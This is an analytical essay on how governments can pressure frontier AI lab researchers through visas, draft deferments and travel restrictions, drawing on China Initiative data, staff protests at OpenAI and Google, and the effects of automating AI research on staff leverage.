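A young man who wants to keep his draft deferment usually has to stay with an employer the state approves of. This gives the employer more leverage over him, much as an H-1B visa does over a foreign engineer in the United States. But to offer deferments, the employer needs accreditation in Russia, critical status in Ukraine or an approved laboratory in South Korea. The government can therefore pressure the company by threatening to withdraw that approval, without naming any employee.

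Travel controls give a Chinese company no comparable advantage. They may make recruiting harder, since a gifted engineer might prefer an employer whose staff can still attend conferences abroad. If officials restrict an engineer because of his personal importance, moving from DeepSeek to Alibaba will not free him, whereas a Russian programmer can move to another accredited company and keep his deferment.

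The two methods also affect different people. Russia's draft deferment doesn't matter to women or to men over 30, and South Korea's system no longer restricts a man once he has finished his service, so neither affects many of the people who lead AI research. China can stop a 45-year-old chief scientist of either sex from leaving the country for as long as officials consider the work important, much as the United States kept Qian Xuesen from leaving for five years.

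The state can openly offer a deferment to encourage a researcher to stay, whereas a travel restriction gives her a reason to leave before officials notice her. Bloomberg raised this risk for engineers with international ambitions, who may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. For example, a graduate in Hangzhou who expects to be on the travel-restriction list at 30 would do best to accept a foreign job at 24.

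## How strong the hold is: departure, refusal and automated research

A graduate who leaves Hangzhou at 24 gets out before officials have restricted their travel. Most researchers think about such restrictions later, when they already have something to lose. Whether they then do what officials want depends partly on how good their other offers are, how many colleagues will stand with them, and how much the lab still needs human researchers.

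### When an employee gives way

In a simple model, an employee gives way when the extra chance of a penalty from refusing, multiplied by the loss the penalty would cause her, exceeds her loss from complying. If officials mean to punish her whatever she does, she gains nothing by obeying.

Suppose officials hint that three engineers at a frontier lab should take their names off an open letter criticizing the government's AI policy. One has an H-1B visa, one is a permanent resident, and one is a citizen with a security clearance. Each would remove her name for $20,000 but not for less, so her cost of complying is $20,000. All the numbers are invented.

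| | Visa holder | Permanent resident | Citizen with a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty she fears | Loss of visa and job | Detention and removal | Loss of clearance |
| Extra chance of it if she refuses | 5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| What it would cost her | $1 million | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Takes her name off? | Yes | No | No |
| Chance at which she would give way | 2% | 1% | 5% |

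The permanent resident would give way at a lower risk than the visa holder because she has more to lose, with a house and children at school. She holds out only because she is much harder to deport. If she read about an arrest like Mahmoud Khalil's and raised her estimate of the risk from 0.5 to 2 percent, her expected loss would rise to $40,000 and she would withdraw her name too, even though the law had not changed. A citizen without a clearance has little that officials can easily take away.

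Threats work best when officials ask for little. If they wanted the visa holder to falsify a safety test, she might demand $500,000 to do it, so a 5 percent chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $50,000, would not persuade her. Most people would be far less reluctant to keep quiet, so the same threat is more likely to secure their silence.

The penalty also has to depend on what the researcher does. The June order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff regardless of their opinions, so none of them could regain access by behaving differently, and only the company could bargain.

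Real people do not weigh risks as neatly as the people in the model. A cautious engineer with no savings may give in at a much lower risk than the table shows, and a stubborn one may refuse whatever the risk. The model also leaves out the harm a threat does to the state, which depends on how many researchers it drives away.

### Departures after the China Initiative

A good offer from abroad makes losing a visa less frightening. If moving to her lab's London office would cost the visa holder only $200,000, her expected loss would fall to $10,000 and she would leave her name on the letter. The government might then lose her altogether, as it lost Qian Xuesen.

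The best evidence on how many researchers leave under pressure comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a preprint led by the sociologist Yu Xie, the initiative mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin. They were most often accused of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The department openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen.

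Counts of the cases differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) used Justice Department statistics, which showed 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions in nearly three years. AAJA Voices cites a count by *MIT Technology Review* that also included company employees and others, and found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases. About 75 percent of the cases had not produced a conviction by December 2021, though some were still open. The department made counting harder in November 2021, when it removed at least 20 cases from its online list without explanation, according to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. Several of those cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal.

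The harm a case did to the accused depended partly on the employer. After agents arrested MIT professor Gang Chen in January 2021, MIT paid his legal costs and more than 170 of its professors signed a letter supporting him. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu after his arrest in 2020 and reinstated him only after a judge had cleared him, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) reported that a judge had acquitted the University of Kansas's Franklin Tao of fraud. An appeals court overturned his remaining conviction, for making a false statement, in 2024.

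The Justice Department ended the initiative on February 23, 2022. *Caught in the crossfire*, the published version of the study by Xie, Lin and colleagues, tracked scientists' moves between countries using the institutions listed on more than 200 million papers. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University center that studies China's economy, departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who moved went to China. Most China-born scientists still intended to stay in the United States.

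The study could show when people moved but not their reasons, and the initiative probably did not cause the whole increase. Return migration had been rising steadily, Chinese universities were offering attractive posts, and the pandemic disrupted careers in both countries.

Xie and his colleagues also asked scientists directly. They surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American institutions between December 2021 and March 2022, according to Xinhua (2023), China's state news agency. They asked how safe the scientists felt, whether they had changed how they worked, and whether they had thought of leaving:

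- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research.
- 65 percent worried about collaborating with researchers or institutions in China.
- 45 percent avoided applying for federal grants.
- 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 86 percent found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier.

The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists had founded in response to Chen's case (China Daily, 2023). People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and it is much easier to think about leaving than to leave. But in another survey, led by researchers in Arizona, 42 percent of scientists of Chinese descent said the crackdown had affected their plans to stay in the country, according to Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US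 surveillance*.

The share avoiding federal grants fits the model well. The government investigated about 150 academics out of many thousands of Chinese descent, so the risk to any one of them was small. But an investigation could end a career, and a scientist could reduce her risk simply by not applying for federal grants. The government had not asked anyone to stop applying, and it lost research it might have wanted to fund.

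It also lost some of the work of people who stayed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, ran its own investigations into scientists' ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterward, and their publications had less impact. Two of the twelve scientists interviewed for the study had lost their NIH funding for several years.

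There is little newer evidence. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) mentions that many Chinese scientists have left but relies on earlier research for the claim. For AI, the best evidence is still Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers were at US institutions in both 2019 and 2025, a high rate for a group with excellent offers from China. But their data end too early to reflect the visa and green card policies of late 2025 and 2026.

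None of this shows what staff at frontier labs would do. Xie and his colleagues surveyed academics, many of whom depended on federal grants, and prosecutors based most of their cases on the disclosure rules for those grants. A researcher at OpenAI has no grant to lose and may earn many times a professor's salary, so she has a stronger reason to stay. Tracking people through their publications would also work badly for labs that keep much of their research secret. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to Beijing without publishing in either place would not appear in the data.

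Leaving also does little to help some of the people most exposed to state leverage. A Canadian can go home and keep most of her freedom, but a Chinese engineer who returns to a leading lab in Hangzhou may need permission for her next trip abroad.

### Staff acting together

Employees can also stay and refuse as a group. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

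OpenAI's staff had unusual advantages. They mostly agreed with one another, they stood to gain from a coming share sale that depended on the company's survival, and another employer was ready to hire them all. That employer, Microsoft, sponsors thousands of foreign workers, so it could have filed new petitions for those on visas. The staff were also opposing a board that would have had nothing left to run if they resigned. The government does not need a lab's employees in the same way, and a visa holder in a dispute with the immigration service has no other agency to apply to.

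The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 gave employees of Google and OpenAI a reason to act together against a government demand. They signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers accused the Pentagon of playing the two companies off against each other. They argued that this could work only while employees at each company were unsure what those at the other thought.

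Early reports counted about 225 signatures, and Fortune (2026) put the number at nearly 900 by March 10. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic sued, employees of both rival companies filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the controversy.

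Google made its own deal with the Pentagon despite the letters. In 2018, thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage, and Google then let it lapse. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google has since closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees used to organize. By then, a new open letter against military uses had about a thousand signatures, but there was little other organized resistance.

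Nobody appears to know whether visa holders signed these letters less often than citizens did. When the Google and OpenAI letter had just over 450 signatures, about half the signers had signed anonymously, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Some may have feared the government and others their managers. The organizers checked that everyone worked at one of the two companies, but no public breakdown shows immigration status. The organizers would have had good reason not to ask about it, since a list of visa holders who had criticized the Pentagon could have harmed the people on it.

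Joining a large group protects a visa holder less than it protects a citizen. Suppose 900 people sign a letter and officials are willing to cancel ten visas in response. If the risk were spread evenly across all the signers, each would face a 1.1 percent risk, and the visa holder in the table would sign, with an expected loss of about $11,000. But only signers on visas face this risk. If there are 300 of them, her risk is 3.3 percent and her expected loss about $33,000, so she stays out or signs anonymously. She would sign openly only if at least 500 visa holders did, and each one who drops out raises the risk for the rest.

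The assumption of ten cancellations is more about politics than capacity, because the State Department has revoked visas by the hundred thousand. Officials might still hesitate to remove several hundred researchers from companies the government depends on, particularly if citizens at those companies threatened to stop work too.

Staff organizing has continued since the Anthropic dispute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement in which about 1,337 lab employees asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The signers included chief scientists and co-founders of leading labs. Asking the government for help carried less risk than criticizing the Pentagon, but the statement showed that senior people at rival companies could still agree on a public text.

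### How much research AI already does

A researcher's threat to leave or refuse work is effective only as long as the lab needs her. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but people still do or direct much of the research.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated some components of the work, but people remained involved. However, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI now does much of the work but people still make the decisions that limit its pace.

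Anthropic's figures have risen fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company data showing that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that by May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, and the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

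OpenAI reported in September that it had built an automated "research intern," which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it was making strong progress toward a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarizes a November update in which OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

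These numbers cannot show which lab is ahead, because Anthropic measured AI's share of its code and work, while OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded at particular tasks. Outside evidence supports Google's report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the early answer is no.

While people and AI work together, automation can make a ban on foreign staff more damaging. A foreign engineer who wrote her own code in 2023 could have worked without her company's newest model. Today she may spend the day directing AI agents, and some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on them. If an order like the one in June barred her from the best internal models, she would lose most of her tools, even though she kept her job. In June, Anthropic's foreign staff could fall back on models that were only slightly older. If the gap between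 models were larger, they might have no good substitute.

The people who remain can also hold up more work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study of how labs hand research over to AI, describes the remaining human steps as bottlenecks once AI has automated most of the others. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of the time waiting for human input. If consular officials strand a researcher in Delhi for three months, dozens of AI agents might be left waiting for her decisions unless a colleague can make them.

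### When the team shrinks

If AI keeps improving, labs may need far fewer people for the same research. Suppose half of a lab's staff are foreign persons under export law, and the lab fills each role independently. A nationality ban would leave a team of ten untouched only if none of its members was a foreign person, and the chance of that is about 0.1 percent. For a team of three, the chance is 12.5 percent.

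A team of three therefore has a much better chance of escaping a ban than a large team, but it would still lose someone seven times out of eight. One time in eight, all three members would be foreign persons and the team would lose everyone, which would almost never happen to a team of ten. Real teams are less evenly mixed than this because people recruit former classmates and colleagues, so some large teams would lose no one and others would lose nearly all their members.

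The smaller the team, the less officials have to do to disrupt it. To slow a lab with 2,000 researchers through visas, the State Department would have to remove or frighten hundreds of people, which would be hard to hide. If 20 people directed all the research, the department might need to delay only one or two renewals. Officials could also learn a great deal about each person, including whose green card was pending and whose parents needed care abroad. In the model, this attention raises the chance of a penalty for the people whose loss would hurt the lab most.

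A lab can respond by choosing citizens for those posts. So many leading researchers come from abroad that it could hardly fill 2,000 research jobs this way, but it could probably find 20 citizens good enough to direct the work. Permanent residents would do almost as well, since export rules treat them like citizens. The law generally lets a lab prefer either group to workers on temporary visas. This would be hard on visa holders, whom a lab might pass over for its most important jobs because of what the government could do to them.

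Automation makes that answer easier but also takes power from the staff. OpenAI's employees could overrule their board in 2023 because the company could not function without them. If AI could have done most of their work, the directors could have let them go. Similarly, Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce how many people must cooperate before someone can seize or consolidate power. A state that no longer gained much by threatening a lab's researchers would also have less to fear from their refusal, and it could direct its pressure at the company's executives, models and data centers instead.

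For the next few years, the labs will probably still have a few people they cannot quickly replace, some of them foreigners. A lab that wants citizens or permanent residents to be able to take over has to train them in advance. In June the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to take its models down, which would be too little time to hand over a training run that only one engineer understands.
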